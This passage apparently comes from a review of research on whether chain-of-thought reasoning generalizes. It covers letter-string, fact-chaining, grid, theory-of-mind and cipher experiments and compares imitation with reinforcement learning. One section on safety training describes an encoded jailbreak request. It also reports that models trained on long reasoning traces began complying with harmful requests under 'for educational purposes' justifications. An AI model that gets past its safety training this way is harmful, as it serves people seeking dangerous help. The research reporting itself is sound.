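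In the format tests, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the query. With 5 per cent noise, accuracy fell from 100 to 32 per cent for LLaMA3-8B and to 10 per cent for Qwen3-14B, and with 30 per cent noise both were at about 1 per cent or below. Insertions lowered accuracy the most. Changes to the letters and operation labels lowered it more than changes to the rest of the query, which is unsurprising because deleting a letter or a label changes the problem as well as its format. In one of the published failures, the query had lost one of its two labels, so the model faced a one-operation problem after training only on two-operation problems.

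Models trained from scratch with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) showed the same pattern. Larger models recovered faster during fine-tuning but generalized no better beyond their training data.

### A theorem that cannot show failure

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test risk ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

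The test risk is the average loss on the test distribution, B is the largest possible loss and n is the number of training examples. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of examples. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

In the F2 F2 test, no test query could occur in training, so Δ is 1 and the theorem bounds the loss by 2B plus other terms. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound gives no information here or whenever Δ is at least one half. The bound also can't rank the shifts by difficulty, since one missing pair of operations and a completely new alphabet both give a Δ of 1.

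The theorem is also not about chain of thought. It holds for any predictor, whether that is a lookup table, a model that answers directly or a program that solves every problem perfectly. Such a program has a test risk of zero, which is entirely compatible with the bound. An upper bound limits how badly a predictor can do, so it can't show that a model must fail. (Strictly speaking, the proof also requires a predictor chosen before anyone draws the training examples, which excludes a model trained on them.)

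A second theorem predicts that success declines exponentially as a problem becomes more novel. However, it assumes that each new letter, operation or combination independently multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one, which is already most of the conclusion. The evidence for brittleness therefore comes from the experiments.

### Combining facts learned one at a time

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, also trained small models from scratch but got nearly the opposite result. They generated 40,000 artificial facts linking 2,000 entities through 200 relations. They illustrate the task with two real facts, that Lima is the capital of Peru and that Peru has the Andes. An example of a two-step question is which natural feature belongs to the country whose capital is Lima.

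The training data contained every fact on its own, along with two-step questions from which the researchers excluded 5 per cent of the facts. Each test question combined two of these excluded facts, so the model had been trained on both facts individually but never on a two-step question that used either.

A model trained to answer directly learned to answer new questions built from the other 95 per cent of facts, but only after very long training. It made no progress on questions built from the facts kept out, even after millions of training steps. A model trained to name the intermediate entity first (Peru, in the illustration) was nearly perfect on new questions built from the 95 per cent within about 4,000 steps, and eventually mastered questions built from the facts kept out too.

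Yao and colleagues say that the pairs of relations in the test were also new. But their appendix describes a split by individual facts, which doesn't guarantee this, because the same two relations could have linked other entities in training. The test clearly shows that the model could chain facts it had learned in isolation, but it is less clear that the type of chain was new.

The researchers also projected the model's internal state at each layer onto the vocabulary to see which entity it corresponded to, and replaced individual states to see which ones affected the answer. A model that answers directly has to find Peru in its lower layers and the Andes in its upper layers, in a single pass. Presumably the upper layers never learn to retrieve a fact that no training question used as a second step. Once the model has written "Peru", it can start the second lookup from the first layer, with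 the same weights that learned the single fact, and two layers were enough for this.

The model also tolerated some errors in its training data. Wrong answers to the second step had little effect when they appeared in fewer than 20 per cent of the two-step examples. Errors in both steps did far more damage, even at 5 or 10 per cent.

Yao and colleagues' experiment, like Zhao and colleagues', is more convincing than their theory. Their error bound divides the difference between the test and training distributions by the number of training examples, so it approaches zero as the training set grows, however different the test problems are. That can't be right in general, because if a rule fails more often on the test problems than on the training problems, more training problems do not close the gap.

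### A bound built from single steps

A more useful bound comes from Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. It limits the risk on a task the model has never seen by the risks of its steps:

risk on the whole task ≤ (Bk / ln 2) × (risk of step 1 + … + risk of step T)

T is the number of steps, k is the number of tokens in each step, and B is again the largest possible loss. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, capped at B.

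The proof uses the first mistake in a chain. Everything the model wrote before that mistake is correct, so the model is in a correct state. It always writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability, so if it writes a wrong token, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token is then at least ln 2, and the average loss over the k tokens of the step is at least (ln 2)/k. Every failed chain therefore contains a step with at least this average loss, so chains can't fail often if the step losses are small.

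Suppose a chain has five steps of ten tokens each, and the average loss at every step is 0.001. By the same argument, the chance of any mistake in the chain is at most 10/0.693 × 0.005, or about 7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues needed assumptions about stability in their decomposition into benefit and cost to limit how far errors spread. Liang and colleagues avoid these assumptions by treating any mistake as a total failure.

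Unlike the total variation bound, this one can stay small when the whole problem is completely new, but only if the individual steps and the states in which the model meets them are familiar. If the training data for a step come from a different distribution, the bound gains a term for that step, equal to the largest difference in risk between the two distributions for any predictor under consideration. For an operation that never occurred in training, this term can be so large that the bound gives no useful guarantee. The theory is therefore compatible with the zeros that Zhao and colleagues found for unknown operations.

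Liang and colleagues also show that when one model handles every step, pooling the examples from all the steps makes the part of the bound due to limited data grow only as the square root of T/n, where n is the number of examples per step. The sum of the step risks can still grow in proportion to T, and they construct a task in which it does and the final risk grows with it.

### From three operations to nine

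To test the theory, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, on strings of six Greek letters. Their task, Atom-Task, has five operations: reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling every letter, removing consecutive duplicates, and moving the first letter to the end. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps in total, whether they came alone or in chains. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

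| Training chains | Output | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Written steps | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 steps | Written steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 and 5 steps | Written steps | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 1 step | Direct answer | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 steps | Direct answer | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 steps | Direct answer | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

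Training on single steps alone was not enough for long chains. The first model solved 91.8 per cent of three-step chains but only 22 per cent of nine-step chains. With a constant error rate per step, it would have solved about 77 per cent of the nine-step chains. The error rate may have risen because the doubling operation makes strings grow, so long chains produce strings unlike those in training. Training instead on 1,666 three-step chains, or on 1,333 chains of three and five steps, largely fixed the problem.

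Liang and colleagues then removed one operation from all the multi-step training chains and left it only in single-step examples, which is close to the new-combination test of Zhao and colleagues. On five-step chains, accuracy was 85 to 97 per cent with written steps, depending on the missing operation, and 17 to 36 per cent with direct answers. On nine-step chains, accuracy with written steps was 67 to 87 per cent. If the test chains use the five operations equally often, about 87 per cent of nine-step chains contain the missing operation. A model that failed whenever a chain contained that operation would therefore have scored at most about 13 per cent.

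The theory also requires each written state to contain everything the next step needs. The full format restated the current string and the remaining operations at the start of every step. Without this restatement, average accuracy fell from 96.9 to 95.6 per cent on three-step problems and from 85.4 to 67.6 per cent on seven-step problems. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers falsified or deleted parts of up to 20 per cent of the training steps.

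Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after fine-tuning two models on 30,000 examples from another mathematics collection. Llama2-7B scored 39 per cent when trained with steps and 8 per cent when trained on answers alone, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 79 and 19 per cent. Choosing training examples that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer changed these results by less than 3 points. These results are weak evidence about distribution shift, however, because they describe the two collections as belonging to the same family, and Qwen already scored 64 per cent before the fine-tuning.

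### How fine the steps are and what they record

If the individual steps have to be familiar, smaller steps should help, since each is easier to practise and more likely to recur in other problems. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, tested this on several compound tasks by varying how finely the training traces divided the work. Models trained on finer steps generalized better. Models trained only on questions and answers did almost perfectly on the training distribution but failed badly outside it, even with more than 10 million examples. Models trained with steps needed much less data to match them. Finer steps also make chains longer, with more places to go wrong, so dividing further presumably stops helping at some point.

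The information a step records can matter even more than the step's size. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts text and images, to guide a player across a grid to a treasure without falling into a lake. The model trained on 1,000 maps, from 3×3 to 6×6 squares, and always answered with a list of moves.

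The researchers kept the maps the same and changed what the model wrote before its answer. In one format, a description, the model gives the reason for each move (for example, the player goes up because the treasure is up or to the right) but never states the player's current position. In another, a coordinate trace, it lists the positions of the player, treasure and lakes after every move. In a third, it imitates A*, a standard search algorithm, and keeps lists of the squares it has explored and those it has yet to explore.

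The next table shows percentage accuracy when the model received the map as coordinates. In both new tests, the treasure was further from the player than in any training map. For the last column, the researchers trained separate models on the small maps embedded in 10×10 grids, so that only the distance was new in the test.

| Written before the answer | Familiar sizes | Larger maps, new distances | Same-size maps, new distances |
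|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87 | 7 | 0 |
| Description | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Coordinates | 93 | 75 | 36 |
| Coordinates and description | 95 | 83 | 55 |
| A* search | 98 | 74 | 62 |

On familiar maps the formats differ by only a few points, and those results don't predict which models will generalize. When treasures were distant, recording the current position helped greatly, while explaining each move in writing barely helped. Training on every shortest route for each map, instead of just one, also raised the accuracy of the combined format from 83 to 91 per cent on larger maps and from 55 to 85 per cent on maps of the same size.

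The models still did poorly after other changes. Most training maps had routes that needed only one or two directions and few turns. On larger maps whose shortest route used all four directions, the model using the combined format solved 2 per cent and the model using the A* format solved 17 per cent. When the route had at least eight turns, the A* model solved 1 per cent. A correct A* search would solve all of these maps, so the model had either learned an imitation that works only on familiar kinds of route or made too many mistakes in the longer traces that such maps require. Adding 1,000 training maps with four-direction routes raised the A* model's score on the four-direction test maps from 17 to 55 per cent.

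### Why the results disagree

The models that succeeded had been trained on the individual steps in a form they could reuse. Yao and colleagues trained on every fact separately, and Liang and colleagues kept even the excluded operation in single-step examples. Zhao and colleagues trained their models on operations only in pairs, and two of the three shifted tests included an operation that was absent from training, a case in which no theory of composition predicts success.

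The number of operations probably explains much of the rest. Two operations form only four pairs, so when F2 F2 is left out, an initial F2 is always followed by F1 in training. The model can learn to rely on that pattern, which fails on the test pair. Five operations form 125 chains of three, and the first label is little help in predicting the others, so a model has to read every label. The same holds for 200 relations. In their reported experiments, Zhao and colleagues never train on more than two operations at once, so they can't tell whether a model is unable to combine steps or has learned a shortcut that worked in training. Repeating the test with ten operations and a few missing pairs would help to separate these explanations.

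Whether the trace writes out the current state explains the differences between formats in the grid task and some of those in Atom-Task, but not the failures on letter strings, because those traces contained both the current string and the remaining label.

Model size explains little of the main disagreement. Judging by its dimensions, the eight-layer model of Yao and colleagues has roughly 57 million parameters, about as many as some of the models that failed on letter strings. Size can still matter within a single task. When Neuhaus and colleagues repeated their experiment with newer Qwen3.5 models using the coordinate format, the 0.8-billion-parameter model solved 50 per cent of larger maps with distant treasures, and the 4-billion-parameter model solved 90 per cent.

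The length results are the hardest to reconcile. Qwen3-14B almost never managed three operations after training on two, but Qwen3-4B solved 79 per cent of nine-step chains after training on three. Both models were pretrained and wrote out the state. One difference is the amount of fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues ran 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples, while Liang and colleagues trained on 1,666 chains three times. Long training on a single length may have erased the pretrained model's flexibility.

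No experiment has tested this directly, but results from the smaller Qwen3.5 models hint that fine-tuning can narrow what a model does. Before fine-tuning, the 2-billion-parameter version solved 78 per cent of the larger maps with distant treasures. Training on coordinate traces lowered this to 61 per cent and training on coordinates with descriptions lowered it to 50 per cent, but training on A* traces raised it to 83 per cent.

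## How the way reasoning is trained affects its transfer

In the experiments on letter strings, linked facts and grids, the models learned to reason by copying correct traces. Developers of reasoning models also let a model write its own traces and reward it when the answer is right. Some experiments strongly support the common view that copying leads to memorization and rewards lead to generalization, but most of them change other things besides the training method.

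### Copying traces and rewarding answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on traces teaches a model by imitation. For a question X and a trace made of the tokens Y1 to YT, training lowers the loss

L = −[log P(Y1 | X) + log P(Y2 | X, Y1) + … + log P(YT | X, Y1, …, YT−1)]

where P is the probability that the model gives to the trace's next token. Every token counts, whether or not the answer depends on it. If the trace for the pen problem reads "4 packs of 12 make 48 pens", a model that was about to write "12 times 4 is 48" incurs a loss, although its version is just as good. Imitation therefore pushes a model towards the teacher's wording and habits as well as its methods. In return, it can teach methods that the model would never have found alone.

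In reinforcement learning (RL), a program checks the model's own answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, scores each attempt by comparing its reward rᵢ with the rewards of all the attempts at the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training then makes an attempt's tokens more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. Then Aᵢ is about +1.73 for the right attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all eight are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

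Because the reward doesn't depend on wording, the model can keep its own way of writing and change only what affects its success. But training can reinforce only approaches that sometimes succeed, and a trace that reaches the right answer through a shortcut gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

### Cards and street directions

The slogan for the common view comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through real streets. It answered with compass directions such as "northeast" in training and with relative ones such as "slightly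 right" in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time. Other tests changed the city or the colour of the cards.

| Task | Change in the test | Before (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | Card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images | Card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | Type of direction | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
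| Navigation from images | Type of direction | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images | Red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation from images | Cities worldwide instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

When the rules changed, most of the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning came from imitation making the model worse. The model could navigate with relative directions before imitation training but almost completely lost that ability afterward. Reinforcement learning added only 3 to 3.5 points when the card values changed. Its gains were much larger when the images changed, but the city navigation scores match success on 3, 2 and 14 of 18 routes, so that test may have been very small.

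The "reinforcement" models had also learned by imitation first. When Chu and colleagues skipped that stage, every run failed because the original model gave rambling answers that earned no reward. When they started from a model with too much imitation training, reinforcement couldn't restore its performance under the new rule. The benefit of reinforcement also depended on how many times a checking program commented on the model's answers during training and let it revise them. With up to ten checks, reinforcement raised the score under the new card values by 6 points, compared with 0.5 points with a single check.

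### More varied prompts and longer training

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of imitation's poor generalization to fixed prompts. If every training example states the same rule, a model can fit the data without using the rule, much as Zhao and colleagues' model could fit its data without using the second label after an initial F2. Imitation training with varied prompts and written steps matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks. Fixed prompts can't fully explain the card and navigation results, though, because the reinforcement runs there also trained on only one rule.

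Learning to reason by imitation may also take more training than researchers usually allow. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics questions with long traces from Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at mathematics but had gained little or got worse in other subjects. Over eight passes, performance on most benchmarks dipped, then rose above its starting point. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent and on programming from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent. Outputs were longest around the dip, when the model often explored unproductive paths.

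Repetition seems to have mattered more than variety. With the same batch size and number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9 per cent on the science questions, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 46.8 per cent. Even with longer training, the 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse on all benchmarks. Its answers also stayed long, which Ren and colleagues interpret as a sign that it copied the look of reasoning without its substance.

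They also trained the 14-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic game very similar to the card game. Its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent and its science score rose to 53.0, although it followed precise instructions slightly less well. The training traces contained a lot of trial, checking and backtracking, which are useful in many subjects. A weaker 20-billion-parameter model, InternLM2.5, gained less than a point on a standard mathematics benchmark from the same traces. Learning to imitate reasoning from a narrow game can evidently improve performance in other subjects, but perhaps only if the model already has the knowledge it needs to apply the same procedures there.

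### Reasoning about what other people think

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. "Where does Anna think the keys are?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anna think Ben thinks the keys are?" is a second-order one. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, audited eight sets of such questions and found that four had simple shortcuts. In Hi-ToM, which goes up to fourth-order questions, the answer is nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. This rule gives the right answer to 95 per cent of all questions, and to 99 per cent of third- and fourth-order ones.

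They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM, another dataset with shortcuts. They trained one version to imitate correct answers without reasoning traces, a second by reinforcement learning with thinking, and a third by reinforcement learning with instructions to answer directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
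|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Imitation of answers | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement with thinking | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Reinforcement without thinking | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |

All the trained models did very well on ExploreToM but worse than the untrained model on Hi-ToM, and the choice of method made almost no difference. Writing out steps did not prevent the drop, since training rewarded correct answers whether they came from reasoning or from a shortcut. Language models used as judges rated the trained models' reasoning traces below the untrained model's. Hi-ToM is an imperfect test of theory of mind because it has a shortcut of its own, but the low scores show that what the models learned on ExploreToM did not carry over to it.

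The results changed when Zhong and colleagues trained on sets in which they had found no shortcuts. OpenToM consists of questions about stories, and ToMATO of questions about conversations. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Imitation of answers | Reinforcement with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
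| OpenToM, first-order | OpenToM, second-order | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| ToMATO, first-order | ToMATO, second-order | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| OpenToM | OpenToM, altered so that the answer flips | 46.0 | 66.0 | 81.2 |

The alterations in the last row are small, such as changing "like" to "dislike". The model trained by reinforcement with thinking lost 8 points on them and the model trained by imitation lost 17, so the imitating model apparently relied more on cues that the change left in place. But these transfer tests compare a model trained with both a reward and a reasoning trace to one trained with neither, so the first model's advantage could come from either.

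### Practice in basic forms of inference

Abstract puzzles can show whether a form of inference transfers without any knowledge of the subject. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026), Cao, Tan and colleagues had two 8-billion-parameter models imitate traces for three kinds of puzzle:

- Deduction applies rules to reach a conclusion. The models looked for truth values that satisfy a logical formula.
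- Induction finds a rule behind examples. The models continued number sequences.
- Abduction looks for the best explanation. The models worked back from goals to the facts that would make them true.

The tests were five sets of questions in ordinary language, including detective stories and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. Gains reached 14.6 points but were uneven. Of 64 combinations of student, teacher, puzzle type and training technique, 50 improved at choosing the likeliest explanation of an event, but only 18 at judging explanations of what a pronoun refers to.

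Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction transfers best, but the average differences are small. With the best of several training techniques in each case, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.1 per cent after training on deduction, 69.5 after induction and 69.3 after abduction. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, with gaps of about a point. Even on the detective stories, which call for abduction, Qwen3-8B scored higher after training on deduction (44.5 per cent) than on abduction (38.6).

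The student models probably did not learn valid inference from the traces. One of the two teachers, Llama-3.3-70B, solved only 33 per cent of the deduction puzzles and 16 per cent of the abduction puzzles, and the researchers did not remove its wrong traces. Yet training on these traces produced the best averages on ordinary-language questions, while making Qwen3-8B worse on the puzzles themselves in 43 of 48 tests. The students may have learned something less strict than deduction, such as a habit of going through the premises before answering. The experiments included neither reinforcement learning nor training on the same puzzles without traces, so they can't show whether the students needed the traces.

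### Reasoning over written safety rules

Safety training has to transfer because people keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around it. Usually, a model is trained on many harmful requests with suitable responses and has to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules directly. The developers show a reasoning model the relevant safety rules with each request and collect reasoning traces that refer to them. They then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model to imitate the traces and responses, so that it has to recall the rules itself. After that, they train it with reinforcement learning, using rewards from another model that can read the rules.

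In OpenAI's main example, a user asks how to hide payments from the police and encodes the request with the same 13-letter shift that Zhao and colleagues used as F1. In its reasoning trace, OpenAI's model o1 decodes the message, identifies an attempt to trick it, goes through the policy and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and refused fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalized strongly to out-of-distribution safety scenarios.

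The comparison with other companies' models, or with GPT-4o, doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning over rules, because the models also differ in their original training, their safety data and whether they reason at all. Ren and colleagues found a case in which training on more reasoning made models less safe, contrary to what we would expect if, as OpenAI suggests, models fail partly because they must respond instantly. They trained three models on mathematics solutions with and without the long reasoning traces that led to them. Training with the traces made all three models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while training on the solutions alone had a far smaller effect. A model that used to refuse at once now began with a warning, justified the answer as being "for educational purposes" and complied. An automatic check found such justifications in 67 per cent of responses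 after training with long traces, 31 per cent after training without them and 6 per cent before training. The model had learned to persist until it found a solution, and it may have treated its own refusal as an obstacle to get past.

Training on safety traces avoids this problem but doesn't reliably replace old behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applied the method to six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using traces from seven reasoning models of various sizes. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, even after reinforcement learning. Stronger teachers did not always produce safer students. For many of the requests that a model had answered unsafely, more than half of eight sampled responses were safe.

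The unsafe responses also left the model in an internal state closer to the original model's. Pathmanathan and Huang chose the response whose state was least similar to the original's, which cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28 to 35 per cent on three benchmarks, and by 22 to 48 per cent in models that had also had reinforcement learning. This suggests that the original model's behaviour persists after the reasoning training and sometimes determines the answer. But the experiments used small student models and traces mostly borrowed from elsewhere, while OpenAI trained a much stronger model on traces from its own reasoning model.

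Models trained simply to refuse, without reasoning, also show this inconsistency. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* reports that they did much better on unfamiliar attacks when they had several tries, so they had the relevant knowledge but didn't always use it. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, training student models to copy only the refusals of a safer model raised the success rate of jailbreaks in every student, by up to 16.6 points. Leaving out refusals of borderline requests reduced or reversed this increase.

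### Separating the trace, the reward and the data

The theory-of-mind experiment comes closest to separating the effect of the reasoning trace from that of the reward, because it includes reinforcement without thinking. On OpenToM, both models scored lower after reinforcement without thinking than after imitating answers, and highest after reinforcement with thinking. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.7 per cent after reinforcement without thinking, 83.1 after imitation and 89.1 after reinforcement with thinking. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.1, 77.4 and 83.0, respectively.

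For the larger model, that deficit comes almost entirely from questions about a character's attitude, where reinforcement without thinking left accuracy at 36 per cent, the same as before training. On the other six question types, reinforcement without thinking averaged 85.8 per cent, imitation 86.2, and reinforcement with thinking 91.3. When Zhong and colleagues gave the untrained model the reasoning traces without their final answers, its accuracy rose from 46.4 to 74.7 per cent. But they did not train any model to imitate traces, which they considered too costly to collect, so the experiment can't show whether training on traces would have worked as well without the reward.

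Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate mathematics solutions, either alone or preceded by long reasoning traces. Training on the solutions alone raised its AIME 2024 score from 14.7 to 17.0 per cent, while including the traces raised it to 66.0. On graduate-level science, the model scored 48.3 per cent after training on solutions alone and 63.3 with the traces. The solutions still showed their steps, so this comparison measures the benefit of exploring and checking before writing a tidy solution, not the benefit of steps over direct answers. The model trained on solutions alone was slightly better at following precise instructions.

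*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the reward in reinforcement learning from the effect of the data produced during training. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics and tested on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct trace per question gave a lower average, even when the traces came from the model trained with reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per question. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct traces, the number produced during reinforcement learning, nearly closed the gap, and adding about 98,000 incorrect traces closed it. Fine-tuning on the best mixture of traces, 90 per cent from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10 per cent from the larger Qwen3-14B,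 gave a higher average than reinforcement learning.

Much of the benefit of rewards therefore seems to come from the traces that a rewarded model writes, which a fresh copy of the model can then imitate. Reinforcement still has a role, since it produced the model that wrote most of the traces in the best mixture. Hou and colleagues attribute the effect of data quantity to rare solution methods, which appear more often in larger datasets. They also prove, for a network with a single attention layer, that imitation fails on methods too rare in its data, while a reward for any correct answer spreads probability evenly over all the methods. The proof assumes that the network can already match each clue in a question to the answer it points to.

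Some of the measured transfer may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2 per cent before training, 45.7 after reinforcement learning and 1.1 after imitating one trace per question from Qwen3-14B. Random guessing would score about 10 per cent, so the 1.1 suggests that the grading program often could not extract an answer.

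## Large models on unfamiliar versions of familiar problems

Researchers outside the developer cannot control what a large commercial model is trained on, so they usually test it on unfamiliar problems by changing a familiar task. A model that has learned a general procedure should perform as well on a rare version as on a common one, provided both take the same amount of work. This condition is hard to meet because rare versions also tend to take more work.

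### A cipher whose hardest version is the most common

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses a task that avoids the problem. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the scores are out of date. But the design is still one of the clearest ways to find out what kind of reasoning a model's written steps amount to.

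A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. FDW was written with a shift of 3, so a reader can decode it by counting back three places from each letter. The counts are E, D, C from F, then C, B, A from D, and V, U, T from W. The last letters of the three counts spell CAT.

Decoding a shift of 12 means counting each letter back 12 places. Beyond 13 it is quicker to count forward, because the alphabet wraps round, so one place forward undoes a shift of 25. A shift of n therefore takes n or 26 − n moves per letter, whichever is smaller, which makes 13 the hardest shift. It is also by far the most common on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and it is the F1 that Zhao and colleagues apply to letter strings. If a model does best at 13, the reason can't be that 13 is easy. Shifts of 1 and 3 are less informative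 because they are easy and also appear in many tutorials.

The decoded word can be any string, so the researchers could also vary how likely the answer was as text. They measured this by the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, gave the word after "The word is". The strings ranged from words such as "mariner" and "paywall" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". All had seven letters and two tokens, so that differences in how the model splits up words would not affect the results. There were 100 strings at each of five levels of probability, each encoded with 25 shifts, so GPT-4 had 12,500 messages to decode for each style of prompt.

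Different kinds of reasoning predict different patterns:

- Symbolic reasoning applies exact rules. Accuracy should be 100 per cent at every shift and for every word.
- Noisy reasoning applies the same rules but sometimes slips. If every move of one place succeeded 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a seven-letter word would come out right 93 per cent of the time at a shift of 1, 43 per cent at 12 and 40 per cent at 13. Accuracy would then climb back to 93 per cent at 25.
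- Memorization works only for versions that occur often in the training data, so accuracy should be high at 13 and poor at rare shifts.
- Probability-driven reasoning favours answers that are likely in themselves. Accuracy should be higher for "mariner" than for "xcbrouw", although the procedure is identical.

When decoding shift ciphers, GPT-4 combined noisy reasoning with memorization and a preference for probable answers. It scored zero at most shifts when it answered directly, but its average rose to 32 per cent when the prompt asked it to decode one letter at a time. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered between 20 and 25, as noisy reasoning predicts, but it also peaked at 13, where noisy reasoning predicts the lowest point. At that shift, GPT-4 got 70 per cent of the most probable words right and 26 per cent of the least probable. In a statistical analysis of its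 successes and failures, the amount of work, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer each had a clear separate effect. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

Memorization alone can't explain these results. Written steps helped at shifts that are rare on the internet, and accuracy recovered towards a shift of 25 as the number of places each letter had to move fell. Some of the mistakes also came from following a procedure. At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved letters the right number of places in the wrong direction, for example four back instead of four forward for a shift of 22.

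The results also contradict the opposite claim, that the model reasons symbolically, because exact rules would work equally well for shifts of 12 and 13, and for words and nonsense. GPT-4 could do the necessary arithmetic. When Prabhakar and colleagues gave it the same task with numbers in place of letters, where 5 becomes (5 − 13) mod 26 = 18, it was nearly perfect at every shift. The number version is a little easier, though, because it doesn't require converting between letters and their positions in the alphabet, and a list of numbers doesn't bias the model towards any particular word. When prompted to convert letters to numbers, subtract and convert back, GPT-4 did better than with plain letters, but its accuracy still peaked at 13.

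### Right steps, wrong answers

Each step produces one letter, so Prabhakar and colleagues could check whether the final word matched those letters. The table gives the results for 100 likely and 100 unlikely words at two shifts.

| Shift | Answer word | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Likely | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
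| 4 | Unlikely | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13 | Likely | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13 | Unlikely | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

At a shift of 13, the steps were completely right for 16 likely words and for 16 unlikely ones. The whole difference between 70 and 26 per cent arose afterwards, when GPT-4 put the letters together. If the steps give S, T, A and Z, a model that favours likely words may write STAY. That corrects the answer if Z was a mistake but introduces an error if STAZ was right. For unlikely words at a shift of 4, GPT-4's final answer departed from a correct chain twice as often as it followed one.

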